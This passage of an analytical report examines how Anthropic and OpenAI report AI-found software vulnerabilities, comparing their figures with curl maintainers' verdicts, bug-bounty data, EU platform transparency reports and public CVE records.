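The May figures allow a fairer test because maintainers have had more time to patch the flaws reported by then. Anthropic had 23,019 candidates in May, and *Project Glasswing: AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) gives the other totals as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed, or 6.1% of reports. Anthropic attributed the low number partly to its being early in the 90-day window, and said many more patches would follow soon. By November the window had closed on all of the May reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, which is very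 unlikely, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those 1,596. Some of the rest were probably duplicates or mistakes. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the number of each month's reported flaws that maintainers had patched 90 and 180 days later.

Anthropic also wrote in May that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs Anthropic had reported. The average could hardly include the 455 that were still unpatched, so it probably describes only the 14% that were patched quickest.

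### What curl's maintainers made of the reports

Maintainers know their code and have no stake in Anthropic's totals, so their verdicts are a useful check. The best-documented verdicts come from curl. In May, Daniel Stenberg's team concluded that only one of five "confirmed" Mythos findings was a vulnerability, and that its severity was low. Garrity cited this in September as a reason to doubt the true positive rate.

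A larger test followed in the autumn, when Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. People had managed to review only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from the previous six months, so the new service sends the model's reports to enrolled projects without human review, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026).

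The 45 reports that curl received in November came from OSS Scanner. When VulnCheck looked on 9 November, 34 of them were public. The curl team had assessed 25 of those 34, confirming six (24%) as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejecting the other 19. After assessing all 45, the team accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities, so VulnCheck's early count made the scanner look better than the final count did.

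The 11% and Anthropic's 94.2% measure different things. No firm had reviewed the reports behind the 11%, so that figure bears on the 3,225 direct reports and the thousands of unreviewed candidates, which the 94.2% doesn't cover. The standards also differ. If every real bug counts, including the 36 that the curl team classed as ordinary, the scanner was right about 41 of the 45, or 91%. Anthropic's standard may be closer to this one than to curl's. Anthropic says in one sentence that the firms decide whether a finding is "a real bug" and in another that they decide whether it is "a real vulnerability", and it counts bugs that fall outside a project's own definition of a security problem. A firm that applied the looser test could report that more than 90% of a batch was valid when the maintainers would accept a tenth of it as vulnerabilities.

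The May result is harder to excuse on these grounds, because three of the five findings weren't bugs at all. But five findings are too few to estimate a rate well, and curl is only one project, and an unusually well-tested one. Verdicts from 20 or 30 enrolled projects would be much better evidence. Anthropic could ask the maintainers of those projects to classify each report as a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither, as the curl team did, and could then publish the results next to the firms' rate.

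### Three checks on severity

Outsiders have three comparisons of Claude's severity ratings with other people's, and at first sight the results differ widely. In May, reviewers upheld 62.4% of the high and critical ratings they checked. In September, Garrity found that among ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. In November, Anthropic published a table of 1,868 findings in which Claude and the outside firms gave exactly the same rating 88.0% of the time.

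These percentages measure different things. The November figure includes agreement on medium and low ratings, and the May figure counts findings that weren't real as failures. To compare all three, it helps to look at how often the other party agreed when Claude rated a real flaw high or critical.

| Check | Other party | Claude's high or critical ratings upheld |
|---|---|---|
| May | Mostly outside firms | 69% (1,094 of 1,587 real flaws) |
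| September | Maintainers | Between 47% and 56% |
| November | Outside firms | 96% (1,373 of 1,430) |

For September, maintainers gave a high or critical rating to between 47% and 56% of the flaws that Claude had rated high or critical. An exact figure isn't possible because Garrity gives the two overall shares but not how they overlap. The share is 56% (51.3 out of 91.5) if Claude had also rated high or critical every flaw that maintainers did. It is 47% (42.8 out of 91.5) if maintainers rated high or critical all of the 8.5% that Claude had rated lower.

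Most of the rise from 69% to 96% between May and November probably comes from a change in which findings the table includes, rather than from better judgement by the model. The reviewers were mostly of the same kind in both months. By May, they had given lower ratings to 493 real flaws that Claude had rated high or critical. The November table covers findings from the whole year up to that date, but it contains only 57 such flaws, so at least 436 of those counted in May are missing from it.

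The most likely reason is that the table covers only findings on the ledger, which lists those Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the more severe ones first. If a firm lowers a rating from high to medium, the finding gets a lower priority for reporting and is left out of the table. The table covers less than a third of the 6,009 confirmed findings. Duplicates may also account for some of the missing flaws, and the model or its instructions may have improved. But a reader can't take the 88.0% as a measure of how well Claude rates severity in general. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish the same table for every finding the firms have reviewed.

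Even within the table, Claude's "critical" ratings are much less reliable than the overall agreement suggests. Claude rated 302 flaws critical, and the firms agreed on 170 of them, or 56%. They downgraded most of the rest to high.

Maintainers may be stricter than the firms for good reasons. Anthropic says that many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't see when it rates a flaw, and that the firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's because they take these rules into account. If the firms did this well, though, their ratings should also be close to the maintainers'. We can't tell from Garrity's sample whether they are. The sample probably consists largely of flaws with a published advisory, since maintainers usually state their ratings there. Claude's 91.5% also made the contrast so stark, whereas in the November table Claude rated only 77% of the flaws high or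 critical.

The next step is to compare all three ratings on the same flaws. Garrity also complains that the ledger doesn't include the answers used to calculate each CVSS score. With those answers, a reader could see whether Claude and a maintainer disagreed about, for example, how easily an attacker can reach the code, or whether one of them had made a mistake.

### The partner totals

Each figure so far has a stage and a definition, and some of the findings have a public entry. Anthropic's largest figures have no stage, definition or public entries, because they count what Glasswing partners found in their own systems.

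In its May update, Anthropic first credited itself and about 50 partners together with finding more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, then later credited the partners alone with more than 10,000. The difference is large, since Anthropic's own scans had produced 6,202 findings with that rating. If the total included them, the partners might have found fewer than 4,000. The second version is probably right, because Anthropic describes the partners' flaws as additional to its own. That is about 200 per partner, which fits Anthropic's remark that most partners had found hundreds each. Outsiders can't check much beyond this consistency, because Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone had confirmed the 10,000 flaws, or whether the partners or the model had rated their severity.

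The October total of 129,000 for April to July comes from Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), posted on 6 October. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) rounded it to more than 100,000. The Hacker News quotes the passage in which Anthropic says that more than 33,000 of these flaws and its own 5,500 had so far been rated high or critical. Because the survey covered only some partners, Anthropic calls this a likely undercount and expects the true impact to be "at least five times higher".

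Parts of this are consistent with other figures. The 5,500 matches the dashboard, since Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 candidates by then and the firms had been confirming a little over nine in ten. The 33,000 is about 25% of the combined total, which is believable because the share was 20% at Cloudflare, the only partner for which Anthropic gave both numbers in May, and 27% among the open-source candidates at that time.

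The multiplier is much weaker, because it isn't clear what Anthropic multiplied by five. If it meant the flaws rated high or critical, the true figure would be at least 165,000, and if it meant all verified flaws, at least 670,000.

The quoted passage also doesn't explain where the factor of five comes from. Perhaps about a fifth of the roughly 200 partners answered, and Anthropic assumed that the others had found as many flaws on average. That would be risky, because partners with impressive results may be more likely to answer a survey, and about 150 of the partners joined only in June, so they had about half as long to search. Suppose 40 partners answered, all from the original 50, and found about 3,200 flaws each. If the other ten did equally well and each of the 150 newcomers found half as many, the total would be about 400,000, which is about three times the reported figure rather than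 five times. But if the partners who didn't answer include some of the largest software companies, five could be too low. Anthropic may have a better basis for its estimate, but readers can't judge that basis without knowing what it is.

The survey may also count some flaws twice, because two partners that scan the same open-source library can both find and report the same flaw. Anthropic found 1,654 duplicates among its own ledger entries after publishing totals that included them. Separate companies mostly can't see each other's results, so it would be surprising if they had avoided the problem.

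Anthropic could publish the survey's response rate, what "verified" meant, who verified the flaws, and how many the median partner reported. If three companies supplied 100,000 of the 129,000 flaws, for example, the total would be a poor guide to what a typical partner can expect.

"Impact" is also an odd word for the number of flaws found. Two days after the October post, Anthropic (2026) announced a new program called the Anthropic Cyber Mission. It wrote in the announcement that partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

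### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's counts for Daybreak mostly cover fixes, and OpenAI defines them less fully than Anthropic defines the stages on its dashboard. In June, OpenAI reported that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases and 30 million commits (saved changes to code) since March. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. More than 500,000 findings had "automatically been determined to be fixed", and a graphic in the announcement shows only this larger number.

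OpenAI doesn't explain how the automatic check works or whether the 500,000 includes the 70,000. A natural method would be to scan the code again and count a finding as fixed if it no longer turns up. But a finding can also disappear because someone deleted the code, the second scan missed the flaw, or the first scan was wrong. The 70,000 is more reliable, although a reviewer who clicks "fixed" hasn't necessarily tested the fix.

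The announcement also doesn't give the total number of findings, so readers can't calculate what share customers fixed. It doesn't say how many findings reviewers dismissed either, so readers can't calculate an equivalent of the true positive rate. Half a million fixes across 30,000 codebases is an average of about 17 each, but the announcement gives no breakdown by severity, so these could be serious vulnerabilities or minor warnings.

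These figures aren't comparable to Anthropic's 629 patches, because Codex Security customers are mostly fixing their own code and can do so the same day, whereas Anthropic has to persuade volunteers to fix theirs. Anthropic's closest equivalent is Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers. In May Anthropic said that customers had used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is far fewer than 500,000, but the two companies may not mean the same thing by a fix, and Anthropic doesn't say how many codebases its customers scanned.

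OpenAI reported that the first five-day sprint of Patch the Planet, the open-source part of Daybreak, turned up hundreds of issues for review and led to dozens of merged patches. Merged patches in open-source projects are public, so OpenAI could have let anyone check the patch count by linking to them.

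## What transparency reports and bug-bounty statistics have shown

Internet companies have published counts of government demands for user data since 2010, and software companies have long published what they pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The public can't see the work behind either set of numbers, but researchers have found many errors and contradictions in them, and their methods suggest what AI labs should publish.

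### Government requests

Google issued the first well-known transparency report in April 2010, an online tool showing how many requests it had received from each country's government. The data covered July to December 2009, and Google planned to update it every six months, according to its launch post (Google, 2010). US authorities had asked for user data 3,560 times and Brazilian authorities 3,663 times, according to Dark Reading's *Google Tool Reveals Government Hunger For Data*.

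These two numbers don't show that Brazil was the more intrusive government. Google's social network Orkut was hugely popular there, so the Brazilian police had more reason to ask Google for data. Google also left out countries with fewer than 30 data requests, as Search Engine Land noted, so a missing country could have made anywhere from 0 to 29. The figures covered only criminal investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Google shines a light on government requests*.

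The biggest omission was how Google responded to the requests. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Ozer (2010) welcomed the tool in *Google Announces New Tool To Track Information Requests From Governments* but pointed out that it didn't separate the requests Google had complied with from those it had refused. Google soon filled part of this gap. According to Consumer Watchdog, it reported 128 requests to remove content in the first half of 2010 and said it had complied fully or partly with about 82% of them. Those requests covered 678 items, so counting items instead of requests would have given a total about five times as high.

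Governments could in principle have checked Google's figures against their own records, but the requests came from many separate police forces and courts, each of which knew only about its own. Similarly, each Project Glasswing partner knows only its own contribution to Anthropic's survey total.

### What a band hides

US companies also receive secret demands in national security investigations, including national security letters, which the FBI can issue for customer records without a judge's approval. Companies may publish the number of these demands only in bands. Under a 2015 law, a company that reports each type separately must use bands of 1,000, starting with 0–999. It can use narrower bands if it gives less detail, down to 100 for a single yearly total.

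Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) illustrates the problem with a band of 0–499. Companies that received no letters, 20 letters or 498 letters would all report 0–499. If a company's number rose from 20 to 498 in six months, readers would see no change. If it then rose to 502, the company would report 500–999, and readers might think the number had doubled.

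A band still limits what the true number could be. If a company truthfully reports 0–499, it didn't receive 5,000 letters. But the uncertainty grows when readers add bands together. If 20 companies each report 0–499, the total could be anything from 0 to 9,980.

In 2014 Twitter tried to publish the exact number of demands it had received from the government in the second half of 2013. It sent the FBI a draft report, and the FBI blacked out the figures. Twitter sued, arguing that this violated its right to free speech. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals sided with the government, relying partly on classified evidence that Twitter wasn't allowed to see. The digital rights group EFF called the ruling a new low in judicial deference to claims of secrecy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

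Twitter spent nine years in court trying to publish more detailed figures, so the vague ones it published were no sign that it had something to hide. AI labs, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves how much detail to give about their security programs.

Reporting in bands could help readers check the Glasswing survey, in which Anthropic put the partners' verified flaws at 129,000 or more. Suppose 40 partners answered and each published its own count in a band of 1,000. Readers could add up the lower and upper ends of the bands to get the smallest and largest possible totals, which would be 39,960 apart. If the lower ends came to 108,000, the true total could be 129,000 but not 200,000. Readers could also see whether a few partners had found most of the flaws, without any partner having to give its exact number. Reporting zero separately would distinguish a partner that found nothing from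 one that found 900 flaws.

### Two accounts of the same decisions

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to report their moderation decisions, such as removing a post or suspending a user, in two ways. They publish periodic transparency reports with totals, and they send a record of each decision, with the reason for it, to a public database that opened in September 2023. If both are accurate, the records should add up to roughly the totals.

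In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) compared all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own reports. Meta had reported that its systems removed most violating content on Facebook and Instagram automatically, but neither platform marked any record as fully automated. X also described automated removals in its report, but marked every record as entirely manual. Snapchat recorded hundreds of notices from "trusted flaggers" before any organisation had that status, which EU countries grant to expert organisations. This was probably an honest mistake, because Snapchat had an internal program with the same name.

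Some of the contradictions came from unclear definitions. A decision was supposed to count as fully automated if nobody took part in the "decision-process", but the database's instructions didn't define that process. Meta may have counted the staff who check its systems' accuracy as taking part. The reports also covered earlier months than the database records, which weakens the comparison.

Before 2025 each platform chose its own report format, and many didn't explain how they compiled their statistics, as *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out. The European Commission then introduced common templates with set categories and file formats. The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025.

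*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared these reports with all 630 million database records from the same eight platforms for the same six months. The clearest test was how many times each platform had acted on its own initiative against content that broke its rules, which should be about the same in both sources.

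| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the company's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, and YouTube's advertising business, reported totals within about 10% of the number of actions they had recorded in the database. LinkedIn and Snapchat reported more than 25 times as many actions as they had recorded, and YouTube reported about 175 times as many for content other than advertisements.

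Platforms may have categorized the same action differently in the database and in their reports. Snapchat, for example, recorded 1.76 million actions in the database as responses to notices of illegal content, but only 2,961 in its report. Different categories can't explain the largest gaps, however. Snapchat's database records total 2.45 million, about an eighth of the own-initiative actions in its report. X sent 0.22 million records of any kind to the database and reported 20.87 million actions. These platforms either left most of their decisions out of the database or counted something different in their reports.

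Trujillo and his co-authors also compared the platforms' user numbers with official population data. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. The law also counts businesses as possible users, but residents, 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly tourists add up to only 28.5 million. Google itself had written that user numbers shouldn't generally exceed residents plus businesses. It attributed the excess to the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, although the figures were for signed-in users.

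Some reported rates are misleading even if they're correct. Facebook reported that its automated moderation was 100% accurate and had a recall of 52%, meaning that it caught 52% of the content that broke the rules. Both figures can be correct if few posts break the rules. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts do, and the system catches 520 of them and wrongly flags another 22 posts. It has made 502 mistakes (480 misses and 22 wrong flags), so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%, even though it missed nearly half of the posts that broke the rules.

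Trujillo and colleagues caution that when the two sources disagree, the data don't show whether at least one is wrong or they count different things. Agreement doesn't prove that the sources are complete, because the platform could have left the same decisions out of both. The records also don't identify the post or user concerned, so an outsider can count the decisions but can't judge whether they were right. The DSA separately requires independent audits, which cover some of these gaps.

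Anthropic gives two figures for fixes in its open-source work, 629 and 217, which is a milder example of the same problem. A line beside the figures explaining the difference would have kept readers from having to guess.

### Why payment is stronger evidence than a count

In a bug bounty, a company or project pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its software. Many programs run on HackerOne, a platform that receives the reports and handles the payments. A program there can close a report as resolved, duplicate, informative (worth knowing but not a vulnerability), not applicable or spam. If a program published the number of reports in each group, outsiders could see how many were valid and how many repeated an earlier one.

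Companies mostly publicise how much bug-bounty programs pay. HackerOne said that programs on its platform paid $81 million in the year to mid-2025. Google paid nearly $12 million to more than 600 researchers in 2024. Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 researchers in the year to June 2025, for 1,469 eligible reports, or about $11,600 per report. These headline figures leave out rejected submissions, so readers can't calculate what share of reports were valid.

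Payments are still better evidence than a finder's own published count. The company that pays has the code, knows how the software should behave and loses money if it accepts a false report. Most programs also pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a bounty program would normally have refused to pay for the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger.

A lab could use this by submitting some of its findings to bounty programs and publishing what it earned, perhaps giving the money to charity. That would work for products such as Chrome, but most of the open-source projects that Anthropic scans are too small to offer a bounty. A refusal to pay would also be weak evidence that a flaw wasn't real, since the program might reject it as a duplicate or because it doesn't pay for that product or type of flaw.

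Bounty totals are a poor guide to how secure a product is. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied public programs on HackerOne and found that a researcher's chance of discovering another flaw in the same program falls quickly. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to newly launched programs, where easy flaws remain. A program can get more reports by attracting more people, and its total may fall because a competitor has launched a new program. The total will probably also rise if a company starts paying for flaws in its mobile app as well as its website, even if neither product has become less secure.

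The same applies to AI labs. Anthropic's candidate count rose by about 65% between May and November, but the increase is weak evidence that the model improved, or that open-source software got worse, unless readers know how much code Anthropic scanned and how much computing power it used. Candidates per million lines of code scanned would be more useful than the total.

### The end of curl's bounty

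Curl's bug bounty shows how much a bounty's statistics can change for reasons unrelated to the software's security. It began in 2019 and eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. By September 2025 the project had received almost 600 reports and was getting three or four a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Each report went to a team of seven experienced maintainers.

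Before 2025, the team confirmed more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, largely because people submitted plausible but false reports written by AI. The team received three or four reports a week, so it averaged nearly six weeks between real vulnerabilities.

Curl first tried to discourage the false reports by asking people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN's account of a talk by Stenberg. It also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours and none described a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Curl ended the bounty at the end of that month because the money gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

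A bounty payment is good evidence that a flaw is real, but the chance of being paid also attracts false reports, which volunteers have to spend time rejecting.

Curl moved its reports to GitHub in February and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, but still offered no rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). The reports then improved greatly. In April, Stenberg wrote that false AI reports were no longer a problem and that the share of reports that were confirmed was back to 15–16% (2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Reports were coming in about twice as fast as in 2025, and almost all of them showed signs of AI use.

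Ending the payments may well have helped, but the AI tools were improving at the same time and the project had changed platforms twice, so the statistics can't separate these causes. The maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, which curl's decision can't have caused.

The recovered share also doesn't show the large increase in work. In May, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026, *26th May 2026*). If the team confirmed about the same share as in 2024, it had four to five times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

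In July, curl's exhausted maintainers accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). A chart of reports per month would show a sharp drop in July unrelated to how many flaws people were finding. By late October, curl was receiving about ten reports a day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*).

Most of these flaws were minor. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, but only one was high severity, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). It was only the third that curl had rated high since 2021. The count of 22 is accurate but gives little idea of the danger to users.

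On 26 October, curl began handling all vulnerability reports of low or medium severity in public, mainly to get more help. It still keeps serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepted that the change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. Over the previous few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of reports were below high severity.

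Outsiders can now follow most of the team's decisions one by one. Stenberg (2026) says in *Scrutinize our assessments* that each report starts with a public label showing that the team hasn't assessed it yet. The team then changes the label to low, medium or none, and anyone who disagrees can argue for a different verdict.

This openness matters because the team has also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which affected its verdicts on Anthropic's reports. For example, a project might receive 100 reports, of which it would once have accepted 15 as vulnerabilities. If it now treats five of those as ordinary bugs, its confirmed share falls from 15% to 10%, although the reports are no worse. Readers can use the individual verdicts to apply the old standard themselves and see what changed, whereas the percentages alone might lead them to blame the reporters.

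Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week, December 5, 2026* that reports had become harder to count because most now arrive on GitHub. But outsiders can judge the individual reports far better than before, which is probably worth more than a clear total.

### What labs' transparency pages report

Anthropic's main transparency page, the Transparency Hub, mostly describes the company's procedures. As of its last update on 23 July 2026, it covers how Anthropic assesses risks, tests models, protects data and works with governments, and lists the voluntary commitments that each activity is meant to meet. The entry on Project Glasswing mentions the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations but gives no results. It also leaves out about 150 more organisations that had joined in June.

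The hub also mentions Anthropic's own bug bounties, through which outsiders report flaws in its systems, but does not give the number of submissions, the share that were valid or the amounts paid. Anthropic publishes much more about the flaws it finds in other people's software than about flaws outsiders find in its own.

Outsiders can check some of the statements on the hub. Anthropic says it publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, so anyone can notice if one is late. That commitment wasn't in the August 2025 version of the page. The company also says it holds a certificate under a named international standard for managing AI, which outsiders could confirm with the body that issued it. It would be much harder to find out whether Anthropic's threat modelling is "regular", as it claims.

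Like internet companies before them, Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures such as the number of government requests for user data. Their figures on child sexual abuse material are easier to check because US companies report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which publishes each company's total every year. A reader could compare the two numbers to see whether a lab had overstated its count. Nobody publishes a similar list of how many vulnerabilities each lab reports.

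### Where the errors came to light

Four features made it possible to test the figures in these reports, and few figures have all of them.

| Figure | Fixed definition | Stated denominator | Item-level records | Outside party with matching data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security demands | Yes, set by law | No | No | US government |
| DSA moderation totals | Partly | For some rates | Yes, without the content | Rarely |
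| Bounty payments | Each program's own rules | Seldom | Some reports | The people paid |
| Curl's public reports | Guidelines that have become stricter | Yes | Yes | The people who reported the flaws |
| Anthropic's open-source findings | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but most are sealed | Maintainers, for flaws reported to them |
| Glasswing survey total | No | No | No | Partners, each for its own part |

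Definitions are probably the easiest to fix, but a common template isn't enough. Platforms reporting under the DSA filled in the same templates and still disagreed about what "automated" meant. A lab should therefore say how its definition applies to borderline cases, such as whether a crash that no attacker could exploit counts as a vulnerability. If it changes the definition, it should publish the latest figure under both the old and the new one.

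The denominator matters most for rates. Readers can't interpret a 15% confirmed share without knowing the number of reports.

Item-level records can expose mistakes that a total alone would not. Nobody could have found the gap in Snapchat's figures if it had published only the total. But records from the same company can share the total's errors and omissions. Data from outside the company are better, and they needn't be secret or detailed. The Dutch population figure was enough to cast doubt on YouTube's user count.

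The partners hold the unpublished data behind Glasswing's largest total. Outsiders could start to test that total if even 20 partners published how many flaws they had reported to Anthropic and what they had counted as a flaw.

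## Tracing findings to public CVE records

When a model finds a flaw in someone else's software, the flaw often ends up in the public CVE catalogue. The record is useful evidence because the lab usually doesn't write it. The software's maker often does, and it has access to the code and has little reason to announce a flaw that doesn't exist. Many records also name whoever found the flaw.

A CVE number shows that some authority accepted the flaw, but not that anybody has demonstrated an attack. For example, the model found CVE-2026-5446, an encryption error in wolfSSL, only by reading the code. Nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program, according to Anthropic's public entry for the finding, *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026).

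The records may also become less independent of the labs. According to Forkast, Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority on 28 July 2026, but only for software it develops, maintains or distributes. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which AI labs could assign CVE IDs to flaws in other people's software. A lab would need reproducible evidence and human validation, and it couldn't assign IDs for products whose supplier is a numbering authority. For most other products, it would have to contact the supplier first and could publish its own record after 72 hours if no other authority had published one.

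The trial would probably put more flaws on the public record, because a lab would be expected to get a CVE number for every qualifying flaw it discloses, however minor. But for a small open-source project, the record might then be the lab's own claim in an official format. Every record shows which organisation assigned the number, so readers can tell whether it was the lab.

### From a claim to a code change

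The FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747 shows how far an outsider can trace a lab's finding. Anthropic named it in April and said Mythos Preview had found and exploited it without human help.

An outsider would start by looking up the CVE number. The CVE Program's record, *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026), shows that FreeBSD assigned the number and published the record on 26 March. The flaw is in code that checks signatures on requests to a file server. The code copies part of each request into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits, so an attacker can overwrite the memory beyond that space and take control of the machine. The record credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" as the finder and links to an advisory.

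FreeBSD (2026) signed that advisory cryptographically, so readers can confirm that it came from the project and that nobody has altered it. The advisory repeats the credit and gives an identifier for the code change that fixed each supported version.

Anyone with a CVE number can look up the code change that fixed the flaw. In *rpcsec_gss*, the developer markj (2026) added a check that the copied data will fit. Anyone who can read C code can see that the old version had no such check. His note on the change gives the CVE number and Carlini's anthropic.com address. It also identifies the earlier change that introduced the flaw, so outsiders can check Anthropic's claim that it dates from November 2008.

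The last step is to compare the public records with the lab's own account. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026) dates the report 19 March and the patch 25 March. FreeBSD's date is a day later, probably only because of time zones.

These documents leave little doubt that the flaw was real and serious and that someone at Anthropic reported it. They don't show that Mythos Preview found it, because they mention only "Claude" or Carlini. In his original report to FreeBSD, which Anthropic has published, Carlini wrote that he had used a language model to find the bug but had validated it and written the email himself. His account is compatible with Anthropic's claim that the model worked alone, but outsiders can't confirm that claim.

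The documents also differ on who could carry out the attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a score of 8.8 to the record, assuming that the attacker needs a low-level account. FreeBSD's advisory also refers to an authenticated user, but according to the note on the code change, an unauthenticated one could take over the machine. If CISA had changed that one assumption, the score would have been 9.8, which is critical. Readers can trace the difference to this assumption only because CISA published the answers behind its score.

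### VulnCheck's tracker

About a week after Glasswing's launch, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity searched every CVE record for the word "anthropic" and read the 75 that contained it. VulnCheck reported that 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products that connect to them, and the other 40 credited Anthropic or people working with it. Of those 40, 28 were for flaws in Firefox, nine in wolfSSL, and one each in FreeBSD, OpenSSL and the web server NGINX Plus.

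Garrity could tie only the FreeBSD flaw to Project Glasswing, because Anthropic had named it. At the launch, Anthropic had also described flaws in OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, but it gave no CVE numbers for them.

Thirty of the 40 records were public before the launch. The largest group is 22 Firefox flaws published on 24 February. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* attributes the same number of fixes to work with Claude Opus 4.6, so more than half of the April list is evidence about an older model that anyone could use.

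By 9 November, VulnCheck had 442 records. Some of the increase may come from looking in more places, because Garrity had by then also started searching GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's ledger, and reading advisories by hand to catch any the searches missed. VulnCheck points out that 442 is only about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVE records published in 2026 up to then. That percentage doesn't tell us much, because a flaw in an obscure plugin counts as much as one in the Linux kernel.

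VulnCheck also keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and only two of the 442 are on it. One is CVE-2026-26980, which lets anyone read the database of a website that runs the publishing software Ghost. The other is CVE-2026-61500, which isn't on Anthropic's public list of CVE records. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a successful program would also produce a low number, because its purpose is to get flaws fixed before attackers can use them. It would help to know whether attackers used these two flaws before or after the patches came out.

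### Why VulnCheck has 442 records and Anthropic has 230

A week before VulnCheck's update, Anthropic counted 230 CVE records. It counts only CVE numbers assigned to findings on its disclosure ledger, whereas VulnCheck counts every record it can attribute to the company. VulnCheck's April list, for example, includes the February Firefox flaws, which aren't on Anthropic's list. Even if VulnCheck's count included all 230 of Anthropic's records, it would still have about 212 others. The ledger therefore omits many of the flaws that maintainers credit to Anthropic and its collaborators.

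Outsiders can't fully match the two lists because Anthropic names only 95 of its 230 records. It withholds each of the others until the finding's disclosure window has closed and the assigning organisation has published the record. The 95 CVE numbers cover 91 findings, since four have two numbers each.

The early ledger was even harder to match to CVE records. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that the ledger listed CVE numbers for only 14 of its 27 fixed findings, although all 27 had one. For example, Anthropic's entry for the Ghost flaw omitted the number, which was in the project's GitHub advisory. The FreeBSD flaw wasn't on the ledger.

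These gaps probably arose because Anthropic had to match its findings to the maintainers' advisories and didn't keep the list up to date. Secrecy can't explain them, because the CVE numbers were already public. Anthropic didn't update the ledger from its launch in May until a bulk update late in the summer. Even after that update, Garrity found 82 CVE numbers in the main ledger but only 70 in Anthropic's separate list of them.

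The dates on the ledger can also mislead. Anthropic's entry for the FreeBSD flaw lists it as "publicly revealed" on 2 June, but Garrity wrote a week later that the flaw wasn't on the ledger. He concluded in September that the reveal dates don't show when an entry appeared.

Anthropic's entries now link to any published advisory. Anthropic says that an advisory number published by mistake stays visible but crossed out.

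### Mozilla's 271 fixes

Counting the CVE entries that credit a lab can greatly understate how many vulnerabilities its model found. In April, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* noted that the security advisory for that release had only 41 CVE entries. Only three of those entries credit Anthropic (Mozilla, 2026). A reader who relied on credits might wrongly conclude that Mozilla had exaggerated about ninetyfold.

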